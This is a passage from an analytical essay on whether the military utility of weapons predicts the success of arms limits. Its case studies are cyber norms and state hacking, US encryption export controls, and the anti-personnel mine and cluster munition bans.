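A much larger attack came in June 2017, when NotPetya, malicious software that permanently scrambled data on the computers it infected, spread through Ukrainian businesses and government offices and then across the world. It stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 seven governments, including the American and British ones, publicly blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If they were right, Russia broke the norm on infrastructure about two years after helping to write it.

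The Chinese operation that American officials call Volt Typhoon is harder to judge against the norm. In February 2024 US agencies said its hackers had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. The norm covers only damage or disruption, and the hackers had gained the means to cause damage but had not yet caused any. An intruder only collecting information about a power company may also look much like one preparing to shut it down.

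Salt Typhoon, another operation that Washington attributes to China, was espionage. Its hackers broke into American telephone companies, collected call records and listened to some calls by people in politics. The FBI said in 2025 that the operation had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. It angered American officials and may have been worth more to Beijing than any act of sabotage, yet it does not seem to have clearly broken any UN norm. Telephone networks are critical infrastructure, but copying information from them does not stop them working.

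| Activity | Do the norms cover it? | What can outsiders see? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying for national security | Barely | The intrusion, if someone finds it | Continues on a large scale |
| Commercial theft | Yes, under the 2015 pledge | The intrusion, but seldom its purpose | Fell from 2014, then rose again |
| Hidden access to infrastructure | Not clearly | Something that resembles spying | Volt Typhoon lasted for years |
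| Destructive attack | Yes, if it breaks international law | The damage, and often the culprit later | Repeated attacks on Ukraine |

Salt Typhoon is therefore weak evidence that cyber norms fail, since states never agreed to give up this kind of spying. NotPetya is strong evidence because it was the kind of attack the norm is meant to prevent. But no great power has shut down a rival's power or water system in peacetime. The norm may have contributed to this restraint, though fear of retaliation would also explain it.

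### The case that returns rise

Returns to hacking may rise with each intrusion, because one intrusion often makes others possible. Breaking into a company that manages computer systems for hundreds of clients can give an intruder a route into all of them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center reports that a Chinese group called APT10 used such companies to reach targets around the world. Copying data also costs little once a hacker has access, and the agency calls cyber espionage a "relatively low-cost, high-yield" way to obtain intellectual property.

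That phrase describes the level of utility more than its shape. A high yield from the first hundred intrusions doesn't show what the next hundred would add. The returns from spying probably depend on whether someone can use the information. An agency with more stolen files than its analysts can read gains little from another batch, unless software can process the files.

Hidden access to infrastructure may have a threshold return. If China wanted to delay American forces heading to a war over Taiwan, access to one port or power company would achieve little if they could use others. Access to enough of them at once could delay the forces considerably, and further access would add less.

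### Tools that expire and attacks that escape

The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons are transitory. They depend on flaws in other people's software, so they can stop working when the maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. Using a weapon makes discovery more likely, so a successful attack can ruin the attacker's other plans that rely on the same flaw, whereas a missile in storage remains useful after a similar one is fired.

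A small calculation shows what this does to the curve. Suppose a state uses one tool on a series of equally valuable targets, and after each use there is a chance q that defenders find the tool and make it useless. If the first intrusion is worth 1, the second has an expected value of 1 − q, the third (1 − q)², and so on. The total for n intrusions is:

(1 − (1 − q)^n)/q

Returns from a single tool diminish. With q at 10 per cent, the tenth intrusion is worth 0.39, and all ten together are worth about 6.5. The total can never pass 10, however many more intrusions the state attempts.

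Returns diminish less for a state with several tools. If it uses each of two tools on five targets, and defenders who find one learn nothing about the other, the ten intrusions are worth about 8.2. If it uses a new tool for every target, they are worth 10 and returns are constant. The shape of the returns therefore depends on how easily a state can replace the tools it loses.

Exposure doesn't always end a tool's useful life, either. FireEye describes a Chinese group that used much the same tools from 2009 until late 2014, when a report exposed one of its favourites. The group built replacements, some of them harder to detect, but kept using some of the known tools. NotPetya spread partly by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, because many organisations had not installed the fix. Smeets is right that exposure shortens a tool's useful life, but how much depends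 on how quickly defenders react.

Lennart Maschmeyer raises a different objection in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), arguing that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. They work inside systems that other people designed, so they need time to learn what an attack will do. If they hurry, they may achieve little or lose control of the effects. Severe effects take longer to prepare and leave them with more to lose from a mistake.

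Maschmeyer tests this on five disruptive operations against Ukraine and finds that the trade-off limited the strategic value of each. The hackers behind the 2015 power cut spent months preparing, and engineers restored power within hours. NotPetya did far more damage but spread beyond its makers' control, hitting companies in countries Russia was not fighting and some in Russia itself.

On this account, returns to intensity level off and may turn negative, because a more severe attack brings more unwanted effects. The evidence comes from one attacker in one conflict, so it may not apply to a state with better hackers or more patience. It also concerns disruption, whereas a spy wants the target's systems to keep working. Salt Typhoon's hackers could learn a lot without disrupting anything. The sceptics therefore have a good case about sabotage but a weaker one about espionage, which is most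 of what states do with their cyber forces.

### Mythos Preview and the supply of tools

When Smeets and Maschmeyer were writing, experts had to find software flaws largely by hand, but AI has since changed this. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from release. The model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in software believed to be highly secure, according to Gordon Goldstein's Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Goldstein calls it the most powerful cyber weapon in history and cites a press report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA on offensive operations.

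A state with such a model can replace an exposed tool quickly, which brings it closer to having a new tool for every target. This is the best reason to think that returns to hacking are now at least steady, even if Smeets was right in 2018. AI may also weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off if it can study an unfamiliar system faster than people can. At the UN's July 2026 meeting, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states concerned about AI in cyber operations. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records the view that AI automates the discovery of vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks and lets groups with fewer resources carry them out.

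However, the number of flaws a model can find measures the supply of tools, not the military benefit. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. If software has a limited number of serious flaws, fixing most of them leaves fewer for attackers and reduces the returns to further searching, but if the supply is practically endless, attackers keep finding more. The outcome also depends on who installs the fixes. A large technology company can update its servers within days, whereas a small water company may run old equipment for decades. AI could therefore flatten the curve for attacks on well-defended targets and steepen it for attacks on neglected ones.

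### If the sceptics are right

If Maschmeyer is right that cyber sabotage usually achieves little, states would lose little by complying with a norm against it, so the norm should have been easy to keep. Russia appears to have broken it repeatedly, which counts against the view that military utility predicts whether arms control succeeds.

A defender of that view could reply that even a small gain is enough to motivate a violation if the penalty is smaller still. The norms are voluntary, and Western countries had already sanctioned Russia over its seizure of Crimea in 2014. The United States added more sanctions in March 2018, partly over NotPetya, but attacks on Ukraine continued. This reply is reasonable and fits the earlier model of cheating, but it makes the weak penalty the main reason the norm failed, and a weak penalty could undo a limit on any technology, whatever the shape of its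 returns.

The verification view better explains the difficulty of limiting theft and hidden access. Cyber weapons fall into the "dead zone", where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too much other information. No government will show inspectors the software flaws it keeps secret, since other states could then fix or exploit them. Limits on behaviour avoid this problem only if outsiders can see the behaviour. To judge compliance with the 2015 pledge, they also had to know why someone had stolen a file. FireEye saw groups collect navigation technology that could have served a military or a commercial purpose, and could not tell which without knowing the end user.

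Verification problems explain the destructive attacks less well. NotPetya's damage was visible, and seven governments blamed Russia within eight months. Slow attribution may have weakened their response, but the lack of inspections did not prevent them from responding. Better detection would therefore probably do most to strengthen limits on theft and on hidden access to infrastructure. Limiting sabotage would also require a penalty beyond those Russia already faced.

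## Encryption export controls: a failure despite levelling returns

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War and for a decade after it, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Beyond a certain point, a longer key gives its user almost no extra secrecy, so the simple utility view predicts that these controls should have held. Instead, the United States dropped most of them in January 2000.

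### Keys of 40, 56 and 128 bits

A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker can only try one key after another, and will on average find the right one after trying about half of them, or 2^(n−1).

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has nearly 5 billion trillion times as many as a 56-bit key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key with late-1995 chips. The table gives some of its average times for 40-bit and 56-bit keys, and extends them to 128 bits by doubling the 56-bit time 72 times.

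| Attacker's budget | 40 bits | 56 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 7 billion trillion years |
| $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 1.6 million trillion years |
| $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 54,000 trillion years |
| $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 1,800 trillion years |

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work without doubling the user's benefit. Suppose a government wants to keep one message secret for a year from an agency with the $300 million machine. With a key of 76 bits or fewer, the agency can try every key within the year, so the government gets no protection. The chance that the message stays secret is 37 per cent at 77 bits, 69 per cent at 78, 84 per cent at 79 and 92 per cent at 80. Going from 90 bits to 128 adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a threshold return, with no gain below the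 threshold and quickly diminishing returns above it.

The threshold depends on the attacker and rises over time. Blaze and colleagues thought that in 1995 a key of 45 to 50 bits was enough against a casual hacker and a 75-bit key was enough against an intelligence agency, which could recover only about five such keys a year, at $19 million each. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, users need about 14 more bits after 20 years, so Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

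Encrypting a message with a strong 128-bit key also takes a computer only slightly more work than using a weak 40-bit key, so a company that has decided to encrypt its messages has no reason to choose a key of intermediate strength.

### Encryption as a munition

American law put encryption on the same list as weapons, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption at home. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a committee of 16 experts, says the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed.

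The government loosened the controls in stages from 1983. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. The committee could find no analytical basis for the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could buy much stronger products because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

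The 40-bit limit soon looked too low for any serious use. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. It proposed letting companies export products with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977, if they gave the government the technical details in confidence. It would keep some controls on stronger products to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, because export controls could slow the spread of products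 but not contain knowledge.

President Clinton moved most non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's at the end of 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to keep the permission.

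The Commerce Department normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Clinton set that requirement aside for encryption, arguing that American exports could do harm even when comparable foreign products existed. Foreign competition was therefore already a strong enough argument against the controls that the government excluded it from licensing decisions.

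### The machine that broke DES

In March 1998 an American official told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls. EFF wanted to show that governments and companies could break DES far more cheaply, so it spent less than a year and under $250,000 building a machine to do it.

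In July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days. The decrypted message, written by the company running the contest, was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

At that speed, the machine would have needed about nine and a half days to try every 56-bit key, but by luck it found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. But a billion such machines working together would take about 60 billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key.

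Specialists already knew that such a machine was possible. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, told EFF that the news was how cheaply someone could build it. The machine showed ordinary buyers that their keys were below the threshold, though it did not change the shape of returns to key length. A company that had been willing to let the US government read its messages now had to worry about competitors and criminals with $250,000 to spend.

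### Bernstein's source code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" its source code, the text that programmers write and read. At first the department applied the same rules to his academic paper about Snuffle. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech.

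A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 after Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one on 6 May in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that officials could not require a licence to publish it while having almost unlimited discretion to refuse one.

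The victory did not set a lasting legal precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The appeals court then sent the case back to the district court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The district court dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce parts of the new rules against researchers.

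The controls had already produced odd results. Officials let people export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had working source code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. The committee saw some logic in this, since typing in the code would give a foreign government extra work and a chance to make mistakes, but a good typist would make both obstacles minor.

### The liberalisation of 2000

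The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and it took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption products with keys of any length to non-government buyers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could put open-source code on the internet without a review if they told the government where it was.

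Some controls survived. Companies still needed licences to sell other strong products to foreign governments, and could not sell to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) presents the reviews and licences as ways to monitor sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The government had therefore stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the public, but still supervised its sale to foreign states.

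### Why the controls ended

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the new rules as the product of a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. The industry had a lot at stake because American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and their foreign customers increasingly regarded 40-bit products as defective.

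The controls, which were supposed to expose foreigners' messages, also weakened security in the United States. Selling two versions of a program meant marketing and supporting both, so many companies sold the exportable version everywhere. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered a strong version in shops and a 40-bit version as a download. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get, which left them with encryption that a student could break.

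Nobody could measure the commercial harm precisely. The National Research Council committee found estimates of the affected market ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Even the lowest estimate was likely to rise as online shopping grew.

The controls were harder to enforce because anyone could copy a program for free, any number of times, and send it abroad over a telephone line. Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and someone else posted it to an internet discussion group. The government spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was one of the most widely used systems for secure email.

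Copying mattered less in the mid-1990s than this story suggests. Most people wanted encryption built into programs they already used, and large companies were reluctant to rely on free, unsupported software. The committee pointed out that two copies of PGP abroad would not threaten American intelligence, but 20 million might. The controls could therefore still limit the number of users even after PGP had spread abroad.

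The number of foreign suppliers was also growing. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development was spreading to more countries. The 1999 survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

A count of products does not measure their quality. In 1996 the committee read the brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious flaws in several. One British program accepted keys a single character long, which an attacker could guess almost at once. American products were not necessarily better, but they were built into popular software that few foreign companies could yet compete with.

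These pressures reinforced one another. Suppose the controls are worth B to the intelligence agencies if foreigners have no other source of encryption, and cost the rest of the country C. If foreigners can replace a share s of what the controls deny them, the controls are worth keeping only while:

(1 − s)B > C

With B at 100 and C at 20, the government should keep the controls until foreigners can replace 80 per cent of the missing products. If the growth of online business raises C to 60, it should drop the controls once foreigners can replace 40 per cent.

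Commercial demand was probably the most important cause. It raised C, gave foreign companies a reason to compete and created a powerful lobby at home. Bernstein's case mattered more for source code, because a final ruling in his favour could have allowed anyone to publish strong encryption online. The White House announced its new policy four months after he won in the appeal court, so the case may also have affected the timing. But the ruling covered only source code and could have left the controls on finished commercial products in place.

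In 1999, committees in both houses of Congress also sent forward bills to change the encryption rules, but neither bill went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The administration therefore changed the rules itself, under pressure from industry, the courts and Congress.

### The case that the controls worked

If the aim was delay, the controls may have been a partial success. The National Research Council committee concluded that they had done a good deal to slow the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of global information technology sales, and few foreign competitors offered programs with encryption built in. A defender could argue that the controls held back strong encryption for about a decade, from the growth of mass-market software around 1990 to the reform of 2000.

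The controls had some depth by Downs and colleagues' standard, because companies sold weaker products than they would have without them. This effect also fits what intelligence officials told the committee. They knew they would eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages and wanted to delay the loss.

However, few people used encryption inside the United States either, where they could legally use products of any strength. The committee therefore thought that low use abroad was probably due partly to the controls and partly to a lack of interest in security. It could not separate the two causes, especially because the controls had also reduced the encryption available to Americans.

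The delay was also shortest where the military stakes were highest. Major powers developed their own encryption, which the committee described as unbreakable for all practical purposes, and American export rules could not stop them. Smaller governments, companies and private citizens were more likely to depend on American software. Their messages may have been very useful to American intelligence, but the public record does not show how useful, so nobody outside the government can say whether the delay was worthwhile.

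Some of that harm came 15 years after the controls ended. To meet the old rules, programmers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into the software that secures websites, and many systems still accepted it in 2015. That year, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who controlled part of the network trick a modern browser and a website into using it.

Both attacks exploited 512-bit public keys, which browsers and websites use to agree on the shorter key that encrypts their messages. Public keys have to be much longer than message keys because attackers have shortcuts for breaking them, but the export rules had capped many at 512 bits. By 2015, anyone could break the kind of key used in FREAK in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power. About a third of secure websites were vulnerable to FREAK when researchers announced it, and Logjam affected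 about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites, though most of the users at risk had never bought an export-grade product.

### What export denial shows about mutual restraint

The simple utility view went wrong because it ignored where the limit was set. The 40-bit limit was below every threshold that Blaze and colleagues calculated, for attackers ranging from casual hackers to intelligence agencies, so foreign buyers, including businesses with no military purpose, had much to gain from stronger products. This was clear from the estimates published in 1996, so the explanation does not rely on hindsight.

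Moving the limit would not have solved the problem. A limit of 128 bits would have been very easy to maintain, but it would have let foreigners encrypt messages that American agencies could never break by trying keys. A limit of 56 bits might have protected users against hackers while still letting the agencies read their messages, but cheaper computing soon made that compromise useless.

The nuclear ceilings of the Cold War sat far out on the flat part of the curve, but they were still worth having because another thousand missiles would have cost a lot of money and alarmed the other side. An extra 38 bits of key length, by contrast, costs almost nothing and threatens nobody. Levelling returns give states a reason to accept a ceiling only if going past it would be expensive or dangerous.

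The end of the controls can't show whether rivals would keep a mutual limit when returns level off, because export denial is not mutual restraint. A mutual limit below the threshold would also be an odd agreement, since each government would have to leave its own messages readable by the other.

The case is better evidence about how hard it is to deny a technology that civilians want. Encryption is not in Vaynman and Volpe's data, but its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is now part of almost every computer network. A government that restricts such a technology has to keep overruling its own companies, and the pressure to relax the restrictions grows with the civilian market. Mutual limits on widely used technologies could face the same pressure, even if both governments wanted to keep them.

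Free copying is a problem more specific to software. The National Research Council committee thought governments could control encryption hardware much as they control ordinary weapons, because someone has to make and ship each device. The failure to contain encryption software is therefore weaker evidence about controls on physical goods, such as AI chips, than about controls on programs that anyone can download.

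## Mines, cluster munitions and the problem of circular evidence

Analysts often judge how useful a weapon was after learning whether states gave it up, which makes the utility view hard to disprove. Few weapons have estimates made before the outcome was known, comparable to the estimates of key strength that cryptographers published while the encryption export controls were still in force.

### Inferring usefulness from the outcome

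The argument is circular if an analyst concludes that a weapon was of little use because states have kept a ban on it, and then explains the ban's success by the weapon's low value. Bret Devereaux comes close to this when he takes the great powers' destruction of their gas stocks as a sign that they expect never to need gas. He has other evidence, but if the destruction of the stocks is used to show that gas is useless, it can't also count as support for the theory that states give up useless weapons.

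A hypothetical example shows how much circular evidence can distort the results. Suppose that 20 of 40 limits held and 20 failed, and that half the weapons in each group were useful, so usefulness had no effect on whether limits held. A researcher has good evidence about half of each group and rates those weapons correctly. For the rest, the researcher guesses that a weapon was useless if the limit held and useful if it failed. Limits on "useless" weapons will then appear to hold 75 per cent of the time and limits on "useful" ones 25 per cent, when the true rate for both is 50 per cent.

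Restraint can also make a weapon less useful, as Price and Tannenwald argued about gas. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* adds that even negotiating a limit on humanitarian grounds can lower a weapon's perceived strategic value. Someone who measures that value 20 years later may be measuring an effect of the ban.

Matthijs Maas describes a related bias in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Historians seldom pay much attention to weapons that nobody built, and people who do come across them tend to assume they would never have worked. His examples include the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. Some abandoned projects looked unworkable or too expensive, but others ended because of infighting, treaty commitments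 or worries about risk. If people forget the promising weapons that states gave up, they will overestimate the importance of low utility.

### Too few cases, and mostly famous ones

Only a few dozen limits on weapons are well documented, and they are not independent. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. Counting the two bans as separate successes for any theory therefore overstates the evidence.

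Researchers also tend to pick well-known cases. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the campaigns against blinding lasers and mines, which they count as successes. That is a sensible way to learn how campaigners win, but two successes can't show what separates success from failure. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this problem by trying to list every modern weapons technology.

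A single rating for each weapon also hides how much its value differs between armies. *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (Roy and Friesen 1999) reports that mines and booby traps caused up to 11 per cent of American combat deaths in Vietnam, where the Viet Cong used them to attack and harass a stronger army. In 1991 Iraq's elaborate minefields in Kuwait failed to slow the American-led coalition, because Iraqi troops defended them poorly and the coalition had the equipment to get through. Averaging the two cases would understate the value of mines to the Viet Cong and hide the fact that they were nearly worthless to Iraq.

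### Estimates from before the mine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips a wire. The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, but it allows anti-tank mines. It opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999. Unusually, several people had written assessments of the mines' military value before governments agreed to the ban.

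Military experts have disagreed about how useful anti-personnel mines are. In January 1994 experts from national armed forces, meeting at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), agreed unanimously that there was no viable alternative to the mine. In February 1996 a second group of officers, discussing the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), agreed unanimously that anti-personnel mines had limited military utility. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who wrote most of the study, had looked at 26 conflicts and found none in which the mines played a major part in deciding the outcome.

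Neither group was neutral. Defence ministries wanted to keep their mines, and the ICRC had called for a ban two years before it convened the second group. Someone testing the utility view with the 1994 estimate would have predicted that a ban would fail, and someone using the 1996 estimate would have predicted that it would hold.

Later studies are no easier to use as evidence. Roy and Friesen concluded that other weapons could do the job of anti-personnel mines at least as well, although mines slowed movement in small engagements. They were working for the Canadian defence department, after Canada had hosted the treaty's signing and ratified it. In the ICRC's 2004 follow-up, *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, ten officers from eight countries, including Ukraine, found the mines unjustifiable under any circumstances. The 1991 Gulf War may not settle the matter either, since the American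 watchdog group POGO, drawing on a report by Congress's auditors, calls the usefulness of mines there unclear.

### The same treaty after 2022

A better approach is to find a treaty that stays the same while the perceived value of the weapon changes. The mine ban has the same terms as in 1997, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Russia's neighbours, though not distant members such as Panama, a new reason to want mines. If the utility view is right, the neighbours should leave and distant members should stay. This prediction isn't circular, because we can identify Russia's neighbours without knowing which countries left.

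| Country | Treaty | Formal notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | Left in March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | June 2025 | Left in December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Mines | July 2025 | Says it has suspended the treaty; other members reject this |

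On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine ban. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) says they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", which leaves it largely unclear how mines would help them. Poland had a more concrete plan. Its €2.4 billion programme to fortify the eastern border, unveiled in May 2024, included minefields (Notes from Poland, 2025), although the treaty would have allowed anti-tank mines.

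Finland gave the clearest military reasons for leaving the Ottawa mine ban treaty. Its armed forces had concluded that anti-personnel mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. The government relied on this assessment when it decided on 1 April 2025 to prepare to leave.

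Ukraine's position is more complicated because it is at war. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it was withdrawing, which military analysts thought could help slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But a member can't complete a withdrawal during an armed conflict. In July Ukraine instead told the other members that it was suspending the treaty, and in December they replied that the treaty does not allow this, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). UN News (2025) describes signs that Ukraine had already used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones.

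The Ukrainian government has first-hand evidence that mines are useful. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". That claim is also an argument for being free to use mines, so it is not neutral evidence. Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC specialists, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has made the mines much less relevant. They could be right about the battlefield without affecting the prediction, because governments act on what they believe a weapon is worth.

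Mines are now coming back into production. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making them after leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), new use, production and acquisition contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to go off at first and can kill civilians later. Lithuania was the first country to leave the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out a weapon Russia was using in Ukraine.

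No other member followed, but this is weaker evidence for the ban than it seems. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland might leave the treaty, although it had never signed it. Most of the states most likely to want cluster munitions had never joined, and neither had the United States, Russia or Ukraine. A treaty can have few violations or exits either because its members find the weapon useless or because the states that find it useful never joined.

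### The members that stayed

Before the withdrawals, the mine ban had 166 members. Not counting Belarus, a Russian ally, seven of them were European countries bordering Russia or Belarus. Five of those seven have left, and a sixth, Ukraine, claims to have suspended the treaty. None of the other 159 members has left. Global Rift puts the membership at 162 in December 2026, so another country must have joined.

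The utility view predicts this pattern, and the contrast is large. But the five withdrawals were not independent decisions, since Poland and the Baltic states acted together and Finland followed two weeks later. Norway, the remaining neighbour, stayed in the treaty. Its Arctic border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with about 1,300 for Finland, so mines may be less useful to it. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty's text, so its government may value the ban more. Both explanations are plausible, and a single case is not enough to tell which is right.

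Staying in the treaty was easier for members with less exposed borders. At the December 2025 meeting, New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the final report did not reflect how serious the withdrawals were. None of these five countries has to plan for a Russian invasion, so their continued support for the ban does not show that they would keep it if they saw a military need for mines.

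Verification explains the withdrawals poorly. No country withdrew because inspectors had missed hidden mines, and Russia had never joined, so its neighbours always knew it had them. Reciprocity is also a poor explanation, because those countries had accepted the ban without expecting Russia to do the same. A weaker stigma against mines is a better rival explanation. In late 2024, a few months before the ministers' recommendation, the United States announced that it would give Ukraine anti-personnel mines. Russia's neighbours may have found leaving less embarrassing at about the time they began to want mines more.

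American policy is harder to explain by military utility. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower describes how the Obama administration accepted nearly all of the ban in 2014 despite military opposition. He credits campaigners and politicians who drew officials into repeated arguments about the harm to civilians. The Biden administration restricted mines in 2022, but in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy and allowed commanders to use mines anywhere. The border in Korea hardly changed over that period, so these reversals depended more on who was president than on the military utility of mines.

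### Level without shape

The European withdrawals are good evidence that the perceived level of utility matters to whether a ban lasts, but they provide little evidence about the shape of the utility curve. Before a war, the expected value of x mines is roughly the chance of being attacked multiplied by what x mines would contribute to the defence. If a government raises its estimate of that chance from 2 per cent to 20, the first mine and the millionth both become ten times as valuable. Because the whole curve is multiplied by the same factor, returns diminish or increase as they did before.

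Governments' decisions about whether to leave a mine ban also don't show the shape of marginal utility. A ban allows no mines, so a government deciding whether to leave compares having none with having as many as it plans to lay. The total benefit can justify leaving whether most of it comes from the first thousand mines or the last thousand. A treaty that capped each country's stock would provide better evidence, because members would have to decide what a few more mines were worth.

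One figure in the ICRC study hints at the shape. The study estimates that someone crossing a traditional minefield, with three anti-personnel mines per metre of front, has about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on one. If every further three mines per metre carry the same independent risk, doubling the density raises the chance to 19 per cent, and ten times the density raises it to 65 per cent. Returns measured in casualties therefore diminish slowly. The delay a minefield causes could level off much sooner, because attackers who suspect a minefield may slow down however many mines it contains. The shape depends on which effect the defender wants, and we can't infer that from Finland's withdrawal from the treaty alone.

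### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start with estimates of utility made before each agreement. *The Military Utility of Landmines* (Biddle 1994) is the right kind of document, since it predates the mine ban by three years. War plans, budget requests and war game results would also help, especially from officials who were not arguing for or against a treaty. Researchers would need separate estimates for each state and its likely opponent, because a single figure for all armies would hide differences between states such as Finland and New Zealand.

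To measure the shape of mines' marginal utility, researchers would need estimates for several quantities of mines. They could run a war game in which the defender has no mines, then 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and record the attacker's losses and delay each time. To allow for substitutes, they should also let the defender spend the same money on artillery or drones.

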